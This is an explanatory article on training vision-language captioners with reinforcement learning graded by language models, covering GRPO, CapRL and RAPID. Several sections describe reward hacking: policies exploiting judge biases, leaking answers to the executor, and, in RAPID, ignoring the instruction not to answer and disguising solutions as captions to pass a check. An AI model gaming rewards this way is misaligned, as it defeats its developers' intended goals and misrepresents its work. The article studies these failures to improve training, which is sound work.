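# Language models as the reward signal for training vision-language models

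## How a language model's output becomes a reward

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images or video together with text and produces text. For example, it can caption a photograph or answer a question about a chart. Developers first train a VLM to imitate existing text about images. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained, called the policy, writes its own outputs. A grading procedure, which can itself be a language model, gives each output a number called the reward, and an update to the policy's weights makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

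A training step starts with a prompt that contains an image. The policy generates several outputs. These differ because it picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, according to its probabilities. The grader scores every output. An optimisation algorithm then compares the scores and adjusts the policy's weights, and the next step uses the updated policy.

### Why a caption needs a model to grade it

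For a multiple-choice question, a few lines of code can compute the reward by comparing the chosen letter with the answer key and returning 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A caption has no answer key, because many captions can describe the same photograph accurately while mentioning different things in a different order. People could grade the captions, but Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* that human evaluation in real time is prohibitively expensive at the scale of training.

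Older automatic scores get around this by comparing wording. They count the n-grams (runs of one or more words) that a new caption shares with a reference, a caption that someone has accepted as correct. BLEU, from machine translation, measures how many of the new caption's n-grams occur in the reference. ROUGE, from summarisation, measures how many of the reference's n-grams occur in the new caption. If the reference is "a brown dog jumps for a red frisbee", the false caption "a brown dog jumps for a blue frisbee" shares seven of its eight words with the reference, while "a chestnut retriever leaps after a scarlet disc", which could be true, shares only the two uses of "a".

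Scores that only compare a caption with reference captions, such as BLEU, don't use the image and depend on the style and quality of the references, as *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) explains. They work less well on long captions, because two good hundred-word captions can differ far more in phrasing and choice of detail. On pairs of detailed captions in the benchmark *CapArena* (2025), BLEU agreed with human preferences 47% of the time, choosing the longer caption agreed 59% of the time, and GPT-4o as a judge agreed 63% of the time. These results are a good reason to drop BLEU, but they support the judge less strongly, because it beat choosing the longer caption by only four points.

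### Executors and judges

A language model can produce a reward in two ways. As an executor, it attempts a task using only what the policy wrote, and its success is the reward. As a judge, it grades the policy's output, and the grade is the reward.

For example, the policy receives a photograph of a brown dog leaping for a red frisbee on a lawn. Behind the dog, a man and a woman in grey coats sit on a bench, and a sign by the path reads "No cycling". The policy writes, "A brown dog leaps for a red frisbee while a woman in a green coat watches from a bench."

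An executor receives this caption, without the photograph, and answers four multiple-choice questions: what colour the frisbee is, what the dog is doing, how many people are on the bench, and what is written on the sign. The caption supplies the first two answers but is misleading about the bench, and the executor has to guess about the sign. The reward is the fraction of questions answered correctly, which is 0.5 if the guess is wrong and 0.75 if it is right. The green coat does not lower the reward, because none of the questions is about it. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains a captioner with a reward of this kind.

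A judge might receive the photograph, the caption and an instruction to grade the caption from 0 to 10 for accuracy and coverage. If it takes off points for the coat, the missing man and the missing sign, it might return a 6, which the training program rescales to 0.6. A less accurate judge might return a 9 because the caption is fluent.

The executor's reward is narrow, but each point depends on a fact with a known answer. Although the judge's grade can in principle cover every claim in the caption, the set-up doesn't require the judge to check any of them.

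The green coat in the example caption is a hallucination, a claim that the image does not support, so the caption fails on correctness. It also leaves out the man and the sign, so it fails on completeness, which is whether a caption says what matters in the image. *VELA* (Matsuda, Wada and colleagues, 2025) scores long captions separately on correctness (under the name relevance), completeness (under the name descriptiveness) and fluency. One reason to use separate scores is that a grader giving a single overall score can neglect some of the criteria.

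### Choices in building the grader

An executor must not receive the image, because it could then answer the questions without reading the caption. A judge needs the image to check the caption against what it describes; otherwise it can only compare the caption with other text. However, including images slows grading and requires the grader to be a VLM, which makes perceptual errors of its own.

An executor needs an answer key for its questions, while a judge may work from a reference caption, a reference answer, a list of criteria or nothing at all. References help a text-only judge most, but they can be incomplete. If the person who wrote the reference overlooked a sign in the image, a true remark about the sign can look made up.

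The grader can be frozen or repeatedly retrained on the policy's latest outputs. Freezing it gives designers a known standard to train against, but also gives the policy a fixed set of faults to exploit. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in text-only models, includes a variant that retrains the grader, mixing in 10% of historical data, because an old reward model may not be good enough to supervise a policy that has since changed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that with retraining, the grader and policy may develop shared blind spots instead of removing them.

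The grader can be the policy itself. In *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the policy writes a description of the image, then tries to answer the question from the description alone. If the answer is correct, the description earns a reward. The grader here is an executor that shares the policy's weights. This avoids the need for an external judge, which has to evaluate every sampled output at every step and so requires either paying for calls to a commercial model or giving up at least one processor to host an open one. But because the writer and reader are the same model and have the same habits, a description that works for this reader may be less useful to any other.

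A language model's verdict may be a yes or no, a share of questions answered, a mark out of ten, separate marks for several criteria, or a preference between two outputs. The training algorithm needs one number per output, so separate marks must be weighted and combined, and preferences must be converted, for example by counting wins. Coarse verdicts produce more ties, and because of how the update is calculated, a group of tied outputs gives the policy no learning signal.

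### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Most of the systems in this field use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. GRPO samples several outputs for the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. No output is good or bad in itself; it is better or worse than its siblings. For a group of G outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is

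$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Suppose the policy writes four captions of the dog photograph, and the executor answers four, three, two and one of the questions correctly. The mean reward is 0.625 and the sample standard deviation is 0.323.

| Caption | Questions right | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
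|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.375 | 1.16 |
| B | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.39 |
| C | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | −0.125 | −0.39 |
| D | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | −0.375 | −1.16 |

(Some implementations divide by the population standard deviation, here 0.280, which stretches the advantages to about 1.34 and 0.45 without changing their order.)

The update then raises the probability of every token in captions A and B and lowers that of every token in C and D, in proportion to the caption's advantage. Every token in a caption gets the same advantage, so if caption A also mentions a green coat that isn't in the image, the words "green coat" get the same 1.16 as "red frisbee".

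Clipping limits how far one batch of outputs can move the policy. The algorithm divides each token's new probability by its probability when it was sampled. Once this ratio has moved outside a narrow range around 1 in the direction that improves the training objective, moving it further brings no more improvement.

If the judge scores every caption too high by the same amount, the advantages don't change, because subtracting the mean removes the excess. If all four captions get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no learning signal. Larger groups make the comparison more informative. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than older methods, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per prompt.

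Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences. If the four rewards change to 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, the standard deviation falls to 0.125. The weakest caption trails the others by one question but gets an advantage of −1.5, a harsher penalty than caption D received for missing three questions out of four. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias, because the division gives different prompts different weight, and treats the reward minus the mean as the unbiased quantity. With a noisy judge, the division turns random variation among nearly identical grades into a full-sized signal. The same paper identifies a length bias. The original GRPO objective averages over the tokens of each output, so a poor caption of 300 tokens receives a third of the penalty per token that an equally poor caption of 100 tokens receives.

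The last part of the objective is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Leaving clipping aside, the policy maximises

$$\text{advantage term} \; - \; \beta \cdot \text{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

The starting model is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence for each token as q − log q − 1, where q is the starting model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. If the two probabilities are equal, q is 1 and the penalty is zero. If the starting model gave a token probability 0.2 and the policy now gives it 0.4, the penalty is about 0.19 before multiplication by β. If the policy gives it 0.8, the penalty is about 0.64. Training therefore favours an unusual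 way of writing only if it raises the reward by more than the penalty.

*DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. Many later projects omit the penalty, and the documentation for Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a widely available implementation, gives zero as the default. Omitting it may do little harm when the reward is a reliable check on a mathematical answer. The penalty matters more when the grader is unreliable, but it only limits how far a bad reward can move the policy, and "it does not repair the proxy itself" (*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

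### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

A proxy reward is a measurable score that stands in for the designers' actual goal during training. For example, the executor's score on four questions, or a judge's mark out of ten, might stand in for whether a caption is correct and complete. Automated rewards have to take little compute, so, as Yao and colleagues argue, they tend to score what is easy to verify instead of what is correct. Visual content is especially hard to verify with a text-only reward. Replacing human graders with a model still leaves a difference between the proxy and the goal, because the reward then has the grading model's blind spots, as Wang and colleagues note.

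Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally define a proxy as hackable if some change of policy would raise the expected proxy reward but lower the expected true reward. In their example, a robot cleans a house with three equally important rooms, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0, even though that is twice the work. A reward based on a quiz about a photograph can fail in the same way. If the only question is about the colour of the frisbee, the caption "a red frisbee" scores higher than one that fully describes the dog, the bench and the sign but omits the frisbee's colour.

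Skalse and colleagues also prove that if a policy may be any mixture of behaviours, a proxy is safe from hacking only when it or the true reward is constant, which makes the proxy useless for training. They acknowledge that this standard is strict, since a proxy fails it if any change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward, even if training would never find that change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical test, under which hacking has occurred when a policy optimised for the proxy ends with a lower true reward than the policy training started from. By that test, a captioner whose grades rise while its captions get wordier but no worse has not hacked its reward, though it has in the broader sense of the term.

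The effect of a grader's mistakes depends heavily on their kind. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random errors as those that do not depend on the prompt or the output once we know whether the output is truly correct. A judge that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones at random gives wrong answers an average reward of 0.2 and right ones 0.9. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) shows that subtracting the group mean removes the common 0.2, which leaves a signal 0.7 times as strong as a perfect judge's. The signal still points the right way on average, as it would for any pair of error rates that add up to less than one. Nothing the policy writes makes these mistakes more likely.

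Systematic errors depend on something in the prompt or the output. Suppose a judge gives top marks to any caption that opens with "This highly detailed image shows". If one caption in a group of four has that opening, it gets the largest advantage whatever else it contains, and the update makes the opening more common. More captions in later groups then have it, so the judge's error rate rises even though the judge has not changed. Once every caption opens that way, they all get top marks, the advantages fall to zero, and the reward no longer distinguishes good descriptions from bad ones. A judge can also err in the other direction. If it rejects correct answers written as lists, training moves the policy away from lists, which may be harmless.

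A judge's weakness affects training only if the policy samples captions that trigger it. Gupta and Joshi accordingly call a systematic false positive exploitable only when the policy can produce its trigger often enough to reinforce it. A judge's false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs of a given kind that it accepts as correct. This rate alone is a poor measure of the danger, so it has to be multiplied by how often the policy writes such outputs before training. The product is called exposure.

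## Grading a caption by the questions a text-only model can answer from it

When a text-only model answers questions from a caption, the reward can measure either the model's confidence in its answers or whether they are correct. Training pushes the captioner to write captions that increase whichever one the reward measures. An early system of this kind measured confidence.

### Confidence and correctness

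Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Visual Question Answering with Language Model Feedback*, trained a captioning model called BLIP to write captions for FLAN-T5-XXL, a text-only language model with 11 billion parameters. They used 1,000 pairs of an image and a question, without the answers. BLIP wrote a caption, and FLAN-T5-XXL read the caption and the question and gave its most likely answer. In one version of the method, the reward was the probability that FLAN-T5-XXL assigned to that answer:

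$$r = p(\hat{y} \mid q, c)$$

Here q is the question, c is the caption and ŷ is the executor's own answer. The formula does not include the true answer, so this reward measures confidence.

Suppose a photograph shows doughnuts with vanilla icing, and the question is what flavour the icing is. The text-only model answers "chocolate" with probability 0.9 when given the false caption "a box of doughnuts with brown icing", and "vanilla" with probability 0.6 when given the true caption "a box of doughnuts with pale icing". The confidence reward is therefore 0.9 for the false caption and 0.6 for the true one, while a reward for correctness would be 0 and 1. A captioner could earn a high confidence reward on every image by firmly stating some answer, whatever the image shows.

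Du and colleagues found that more confident answers were more accurate on average on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require general knowledge as well as the image. Training the captioner on confidence also raised FLAN-T5-XXL's score on A-OKVQA from 35.1 to 37.9, and its score on OK-VQA, a similar set, from 38.5 to 40.3. With a 3-billion-parameter version of the executor, the same training changed both scores by less than a point. Confidence was therefore a usable substitute for correctness with a large executor and a short training run. But Du and colleagues measured the correlation on the captions they sampled, and longer training could move the captioner towards captions that make the executor confident and wrong.

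An answer key fixes this problem, and *CapWAP* (Fisch, Lee and colleagues, 2020) had already used one. Its captioner saw the image but not the question. The executor, a version of the older language model BERT, answered the question by copying a run of words from the caption. The reward was the word overlap between the copied words and the true answer, measured by F1 score. BERT could also return "no answer" when the caption didn't contain the information.

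One of the question sets came from blind people who had photographed things in their daily lives and asked about them. BERT gave the exact answer to 6.0% of these questions when it used captions from the best ordinary captioner, and to 22.5% when it used captions from a model trained on the reward.

Fisch and colleagues also tried removing the executor and rewarding any caption that contained the words of the answer. On one set of questions, this raised the share of captions containing the answer from 25% to 40% but lowered the share of questions that BERT could answer exactly from 16.9% to 13.9%. The captioner had learned to include likely words without connecting them to anything. An executor gives less credit for such captions because it has to identify which word answers the question. Even so, Fisch and colleagues warn that this kind of reward does not penalise untrue or irrelevant content.

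Because BERT copies its answer from the caption, a caption can earn a reward only if it contains the answer's words. An untrained captioner seldom includes them, so most early captions score zero and give the policy nothing to learn from. Fisch and colleagues therefore first trained the captioner on synthetic captions built from the questions and answers. The problem is smaller with multiple-choice questions, since the caption only has to let the executor pick the right option.

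### How CapRL computes its reward

CapRL, which Xing and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, rewards correct answers to multiple-choice questions. The policy starts as Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a VLM with about 3 billion parameters. It receives an image and a request to describe it in detail, and it never sees the questions. The executor, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, is a text-only model of similar size. It receives the caption and one question at a time. The reward for a caption c is

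$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[E(c, \text{shuffle}(q_{m_k})) = a_{m_k}\big]$$

The reward is the executor's average accuracy over N rounds, each using a question drawn at random from those written for the image. In round k, q is question number mₖ and a is its answer in the key. E is the executor's choice after the program shuffles the options, and the bracket equals 1 if that choice matches a and 0 otherwise. CapRL trains the policy on this reward with GRPO and keeps the KL penalty.

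The executor's prompt includes an instruction to rely on the caption alone and examples with a fifth option, "Can not answer based on the caption". In one example, the caption describes a child waving a British flag, the question is about the flag's colour, and the correct choice is the fifth option. Most readers know the flag's colours, but if the executor follows this example, a caption earns credit for them only by stating them. The reward therefore favours captions that spell out what is visible.

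Suppose a bar chart shows visitors to a town museum: 12,000 in 2021, 15,000 in 2022, 9,000 in 2023 and 18,000 in 2024. A line at the bottom credits the town council. The policy writes, "A bar chart shows museum visitors from 2021 to 2024. There were 15,000 in 2022, fewer the next year, and a peak of 18,000 in 2024." Suppose also that N is 8 and the random draws pick each of four questions twice.

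| Question | Key | What the caption offers | Executor's two choices | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which year had the most visitors? | 2024 | The answer | 2024, 2024 | 2 |
| How many people visited in 2022? | 15,000 | The answer | 15,000, 15,000 | 2 |
| Which year had the fewest visitors? | 2023 | No figure for 2021 or 2023 | 2023, 2021 | 1 |
| Who supplied the figures? | The town council | Nothing | Cannot answer, cannot answer | 0 |

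The reward is 5/8, or 0.625. Adding the figures for 2021 and 2023 would settle the third question and raise the reward to 0.75. Adding the credit line as well would raise it to 1.

Shuffling the answer options corrects for the executor's bias toward certain positions. Suppose the executor tends to choose option A when the caption doesn't settle the answer, and 2023, the correct answer to the question about the fewest visitors, is always option A. A vague caption can then score as well as one that includes the visitor figures, so the question doesn't reward the policy for adding them. If 2023 is always option D, the vague caption usually fails. Shuffling keeps the question writer's placement of the right answer from systematically affecting the score. The executor still picks the right option by chance sometimes, but these errors are now random.

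Asking repeatedly reduces the remaining noise. With N = 1, the museum caption scores either 0 or 1, although its expected reward is 0.625. The standard deviation of the reward is 0.48 with one round, 0.24 with four and 0.17 with eight, if the rounds are independent. If this caption and a worse one with an expected reward of 0.5 are each graded on one random question, the better caption scores higher 31% of the time and they tie 50% of the time. In the other 19% of comparisons, the worse caption scores higher and GRPO would reinforce the wrong one.

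### Which questions Xing and colleagues kept

The reward is only as good as its questions. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model from the policy's family, wrote five questions with answers for each image. Qwen2.5-VL-3B then tried to answer each question with the image and without it. Xing and colleagues kept the set

$$\{(q, a) : V(q, I) = a \ \text{ and } \ V(q) \neq a\}$$

where V is the filtering model, q is the question, a is the answer in the key and I is the image. After filtering, about 75,000 images remained with their questions.

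The test without the image removes questions that a model can answer by guessing. For example, a model can guess that a fire engine is red, so a question about its colour would award a point to almost any caption, including one that never mentions the engine. The test with the image removes questions that the filtering model can't answer even with the image, for instance because the answer key is wrong. A wrong key would take points from accurate captions and give them to captions that repeat the mistake. This second test can miss wrong keys, because the question writer and the filtering model belong to the same family and may misread an image in the same way.

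A single wrong answer without the image does not prove that a question needs the image. With four options, a model that guesses at random is wrong 75% of the time. If a model can work out the answer from the wording half the time, a filter based on one attempt would still keep the question 50% of the time. Xing and colleagues therefore ran each test four times, shuffling the options each time. According to the README for their code, accuracy must be above 0.75 with the image and below 0.25 without it, which means four right answers with the image and none without it. A question that the model can answer from the wording half the time would then pass the test without the image only about 6% of the time.

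The strict threshold also discards many good questions. If a question needs the image and the blind model guesses at random among four options, the model gets at least one of four attempts right 68% of the time, and the filter drops the question. This leaves fewer questions but does not corrupt the reward.

The blind test can miss questions that the executor can guess from a poor caption, and repetition does not fix this. The filtering model sees no caption in the test, but the executor always has one, and even a poor one provides context. Suppose the question is "What is the woman holding?" and the answer is a tennis racket. Without the image, the filtering model may fail every time, but an executor given only the caption "a woman on a tennis court" may well choose the racket. Du and colleagues found cases of this kind when they inspected 100 questions that FLAN-T5-XXL had answered correctly.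 In six, the caption was irrelevant to the question. CapRL tells the executor to use only the caption and offers it a fifth option, which should make such guesses less common, but only as far as a 3-billion-parameter model follows the instruction.

The choice of filtering model also limits what the policy can learn from the reward. The filter is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the same model the policy starts from, so the untrained policy could already answer every surviving question if asked directly. This suggests that CapRL mainly teaches the policy to write down what it can already see.

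To measure how much the filter matters, Xing and colleagues trained one captioner on 20,000 examples that passed it and another on 20,000 that failed it for leakage. The second captioner scored 1.1 points lower on average across five benchmarks. On InfoVQA, a benchmark about infographics, it scored 58.9, compared with 60.2 for the first captioner and 40.2 for the untrained model. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on the filter. Xing and colleagues attribute the small difference to their strict criteria, which rejected many questions that gave away little.

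### How many questions and rounds the reward needs

Xing and colleagues varied the number of rounds (N) and, separately, the number of questions available for each image. The averages below cover the same five benchmarks, on which the untrained model scored 40.6.

| Setting | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1 round | 47.3 |
| 2 rounds | 47.6 |
| 4 rounds | 48.4 |
| 8 rounds | 48.3 |
| 1 question per image | 48.0 |
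| 2 questions per image | 48.5 |
| 3 questions per image | 48.5 |

Going from one round to four added 1.1 points, and going to eight added nothing more. Even the noisy one-round reward produced most of the improvement, as expected if its errors are largely random and average out over thousands of images. Xing and colleagues report no repeat runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point are too small to rank the settings.

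Using one question per image gave 7.4 of the 7.9 points that three questions gave, which is more surprising because a single question covers very little of an image. A likely explanation is that the policy doesn't know which question is coming. If the question about the museum chart could be about any of the years, the safest caption gives the figures for all of them. Over 20,000 images, the policy learns what kinds of details the questions cover, even though it is tested on only one per image.

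The source of the questions may determine what the captioner learns to mention. Experiments by Fisch and colleagues support this. A captioner trained on blind people's questions scored 31.3 on new questions from the same source, while one trained on questions that crowdworkers had written to be hard for a machine scored 16.4. On the crowdworkers' questions, the first captioner scored 23.9 and the second 33.8. CapRL gets its questions by prompting Qwen2.5-VL-72B for challenging ones about the image content. Details that rarely appear in those questions have little effect on the reward, however much they matter to a human reader.

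The gains from this training carry over between types of image. Xing and colleagues trained one captioner only on documents, charts and infographics and another only on natural images. Both improved on benchmarks outside their training domain.

### The Prism evaluation

Xing and colleagues compared captioners with Prism, a framework in which a captioner describes an image and a language model answers benchmark questions from the description alone. They averaged the results over 11 benchmarks, four of which are shown separately here. ChartQA contains questions about charts, MathVision contains math problems with figures, and MMMU-Pro contains university-level questions from many subjects.

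| Captioner | Average of 11 | InfoVQA | ChartQA | MathVision | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.9 | 40.2 | 65.6 | 22.6 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.9 | 56.4 | 74.9 | 23.3 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 48.3 | 60.8 | 80.2 | 24.5 | 34.1 |
| CapRL-3B | 48.3 | 64.8 | 80.5 | 23.4 | 30.7 |

CapRL-3B, the trained policy, matched the average score of a model about 24 times its size. The improvement was largest on infographics and charts, where many answers are words or numbers printed in the image that a caption can copy. On MathVision, all four captioners scored within two points of one another. The answering model there has to solve a math problem after reading the caption. A small text-only model may fail at this however good the caption is, so benchmarks of this kind understate the differences between captioners.

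Prism also has the same structure as CapRL's reward. In both, a text-only model answers questions from a caption, and the score is its accuracy. The answering models are close relatives too. The reward uses Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the paper describes the Prism answering model as a fine-tuned version of it. (The README instead names a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which belongs to the same family.)

The benchmark questions are not the ones Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote for CapRL, so the scores are good evidence that the policy learned more than the answers to its training questions. They are weaker evidence that a 3-billion-parameter captioner now describes images as well as a 72-billion-parameter one, because CapRL-3B was trained to write for this kind of reader and Qwen2.5-VL-72B was not. If that training taught CapRL-3B to list facts in a form that small Qwen models can use easily, its Prism score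 would rise even if other readers gained less. The same advantage affects the comparison with two captioners that Xing and colleagues trained on judges' grades, which averaged 38.4 and 42.5. Switching to *CaptionQA* (2026), which also tests whether a caption can stand in for the image in multiple-choice questions, would not help much.

Fisch and colleagues faced the same difficulty, because they scored their captioners with the BERT model that had supplied the reward. They also asked people which of two captions was more informative with respect to a question and its answer. For the blind users' questions, people preferred the reward-trained captioner 37% of the time and the ordinary one 20% of the time, and called the other 43% ties. The reward-trained captioner had also trained on synthetic captions. On the automatic measure, exact answers had risen from 4.9% to 19.5%. Xing and colleagues'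 main evidence from outside the question-answering format comes from using the captions to pretrain other models.

### Questions about time in videos

In June 2026, Xing and colleagues extended the method to video under the name CapRL++. A video caption has to describe when things happen as well as what is visible, so they used two types of question. General questions cover people, objects, actions and scenes, as with images. Temporal questions cover the timing, order or duration of events, for example "At what timestamp does the man first open the blue door?"

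Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B and Gemini-3-Flash wrote the questions, because using only one model would build its tendencies into the reward. After filtering, the video set contained about 20,000 items, mostly from clips shorter than 30 seconds. The policy was Qwen3-VL-4B.

The total reward adds two terms to the executor's accuracy:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{acc}} + \alpha R_{\text{format}} + \beta R_{\text{len}}$$

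The weights α and β set the influence of a timestamp reward and of a term that discourages very long captions. The timestamp reward is

$$R_{\text{format}} = 0.5\,v + 0.5\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{chrono}}$$

where v is the share of the caption's time brackets that are valid, meaning for example that they don't end before they start. The last term is 1 if the caption has valid brackets and their starting times never go backwards, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a caption has three brackets, one of which runs from second 12 to second 9, and the other two are valid and in order. Then v is 2/3 and the timestamp reward is about 0.83. A caption without any timestamps gets 0.

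This reward checks the format and order of the timestamps, but not whether they are correct. A caption that divides a clip into equal parts and assigns events to them at random can get the full reward of 1, and so can a caption with a single time range that covers the whole clip. Xing and colleagues describe the reward as a light structural constraint. Qwen3-VL can already write well-formed timestamps, and they wanted it to keep doing so while it was trained on the accuracy reward.

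Only the temporal questions test whether the caption's timestamps are right. If the caption says that the man opens the door at 14 seconds when he actually opens it at 5, the executor will probably choose the wrong option and the caption will lose a point. The check is more precise when the options are closer together. If they are 5, 12, 19 and 26 seconds, a caption that says 7 seconds still leads the executor to the right answer. If no question asks about an event, its timestamp doesn't affect the accuracy reward.

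CapRL++ raised Qwen3-VL-4B's average on a video version of Prism from 41.2 to 47.5, compared with 46.0 for Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B. The relative gains were largest on tests of locating events in time. On the three parts of one such benchmark, scores roughly doubled, from 14.9 to 34.3, from 8.9 to 15.6 and from 7.4 to 14.2, but still left much room for improvement. TimeLens-8B, a model built for this task, scored lower on the first part, at 31.0, but much higher on the other two, at 23.4 and 23.1. The reservations about Prism also apply here, because the training reward included temporal questions.

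Repeated rounds mattered more for video than for images. Going from one round to four raised the average over three video benchmarks from 43.9 to 46.0, and the timing benchmark alone rose from 16.5 to 19.5. One question per video again produced most of the improvement, raising the average from 39.7 to 45.2, while four questions raised it to 46.5.

Xing and colleagues trained the policy on images before videos, reasoning that it should learn to describe what is in a scene before it learns to follow changes. On a smaller set of video tests, the untrained model averaged 20.7. Training on images alone raised this to 21.7, training on videos alone to 25.0, and training on images and then videos to 26.1. The last model also had more training than the other two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the order. It does show that practice in describing still images helped much less than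 training with questions about time.

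## Captions that give away the answer when the question is known

Xing and colleagues hid the questions from CapRL's policy. Several other systems show the policy a question first, and reward its description if an executor then answers the question correctly. Suppose the image is the museum chart and the question is "Which year had the fewest visitors?" A policy that knows the question can list the four yearly figures and leave out the credit line. But it can also work out the answer and write "2023 had the fewest visitors". The executor then only has to copy the year for the policy to receive a reward of 1.

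In this second case, known as answer leakage, the policy gives the executor the answer instead of a description from which the executor could work it out. The reward then measures whether the policy can answer the question, which a program could check against the answer key without an executor. The leaked answer does not help with other questions about the chart. Leakage also wastes a strong executor, because an executor that copies the answer can be no more accurate than the policy.

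Leaking the answer raises the reward when the policy can answer the questions more accurately than the executor can from captions that only describe the image. Suppose a policy can answer 60% of the questions by itself, and an executor can answer 50% from such captions. Stating the answer raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.6, so training favours it. If the executor could answer 70% from the same captions, stating the answer would lower the reward.

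### What the policy gains from seeing the question

*Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) measured how much information a description loses when its writer has not seen the question. Four VLMs answered benchmark questions from the images, and then from descriptions they had written without knowing the questions. Their average scores were 0.1 to 3.4 points lower with the descriptions. Showing a model the question before it writes the description could therefore recover little, at least when the model reads its own descriptions.

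The question seems to matter more during training. In *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared captions written with and without the question in a system called RAPID. Before they trained the captioner, captions written without the question led to more correct answers. After training, the captioner that saw the question averaged 53.2 on seven benchmarks, compared with 51.1 for the one that did not. Its reward also rose steadily during training, while the other captioner's fluctuated. Gou and colleagues suggest that the question directs the captioner to the relevant details.

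CapRL's policy improved without access to the questions, but those questions cover the general content of each image. RAPID trains on math and science problems, and a general description of a geometry diagram can easily omit the one angle that the problem depends on.

### How RAPID trains its captioner

RAPID pairs a VLM with a text-only model. The VLM sees the question and writes a caption and, separately, a tentative solution. The text-only model reads the question, the caption and the tentative solution, then gives the final answer. Developers can therefore switch to a better text-only model without retraining the VLM.

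Gou and colleagues first trained the VLM to write better tentative solutions, using ordinary GRPO. They then trained its captions with a variant of GRPO that they call Visual Perception Optimization (VPO). Each VPO step has four parts:

1. The policy, for example Qwen2.5-VL-7B, receives an image, a question and an instruction to describe the image without answering the question. It writes four captions.
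2. The executor, a text-only reasoning model called R1-Distilled-7B, receives the question and one of the captions. It sees neither the image nor the tentative solution.
3. A program compares the executor's answer with the answer key and gives the caption 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
4. GRPO updates the policy, while the executor stays frozen.

With this reward alone, the policy stopped following the instruction not to answer. It began to solve the problems instead of describing the images, and the share of outputs that contained a valid caption fell rapidly. Gou and colleagues therefore added a penalty:

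$$R_i = \hat{R}_i - \lambda \, \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{R}_i = 1 \text{ and not } \text{hasCap}(o_i)\big]$$

Here R̂ᵢ is the original reward for output oᵢ, and λ is 0.1. The function hasCap checks whether the output contains a caption by prompting the policy itself with a few examples. The reward is 1 for a caption that leads to the right answer, 0.9 for a solution without a caption that does so, and 0 for any output that leads to a wrong answer.

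The effect of such a small penalty depends on the rest of the group. Suppose one caption and one bare solution lead to the right answer and two captions do not. The rewards are 1, 0.9, 0 and 0. The advantages are 0.95, 0.77, −0.86 and −0.86, so the update reinforces the bare solution almost as strongly as the successful caption.

If all four outputs lead to the right answer and only one is a bare solution, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.9. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the gap of 0.1 into an advantage of −1.5 for the bare solution. In a group of four, the penalty therefore discourages bare solutions only when no output fails, which happens mostly on easy questions.

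The penalty kept the share of valid captions above 95% until step 150, when Gou and colleagues stopped training the 7B policy. That policy's average accuracy was 50.5 before VPO, 52.2 after VPO without the penalty and 53.2 with it. For the 3B policy, the figures were 46.1, 47.4 and 47.9.

The penalty raised the 7B policy's score on five of the seven benchmarks, left it unchanged on one and lowered it slightly on the other. These improvements are small, and Gou and colleagues report no repeat runs. They also chose which checkpoints to keep by their scores on the same benchmarks.

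The benchmarks probably understate the damage when a solution replaces the caption. They score only the final answer, and the text-only model already receives a tentative solution, so a second solution in place of the caption may do little harm. Someone who wanted a description of the image would be much worse off.

### Captions that also contain the solution

A description that also contains the solution passes the check and earns the full reward. Gou and colleagues allowed this on purpose, because an accurate description sometimes has to include the answer. If the question is what time a clock shows, a good caption describes the hands as pointing to 3:15.

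They also tried a stricter check that penalised any output containing part of a solution. They report an average of 51.1, lower than with no check. However, the paper prints the same scores on all seven benchmarks for two other models, both trained with a different executor. At least some of these figures are probably copying errors, so the result is weak evidence against strict checks.

To test hasCap, Gou and colleagues read 400 outputs from the trained policy. They found 381 valid captions, with or without a solution, and 19 solutions that were either bare or disguised as captions. The check accepted 379 of the valid captions but also 5 of the 19 others, a false-positive rate of 26%. In their example, the output begins with a promise of a description, derives the circumference of a circle and ends with the claim that "this description" agrees with the calculation.

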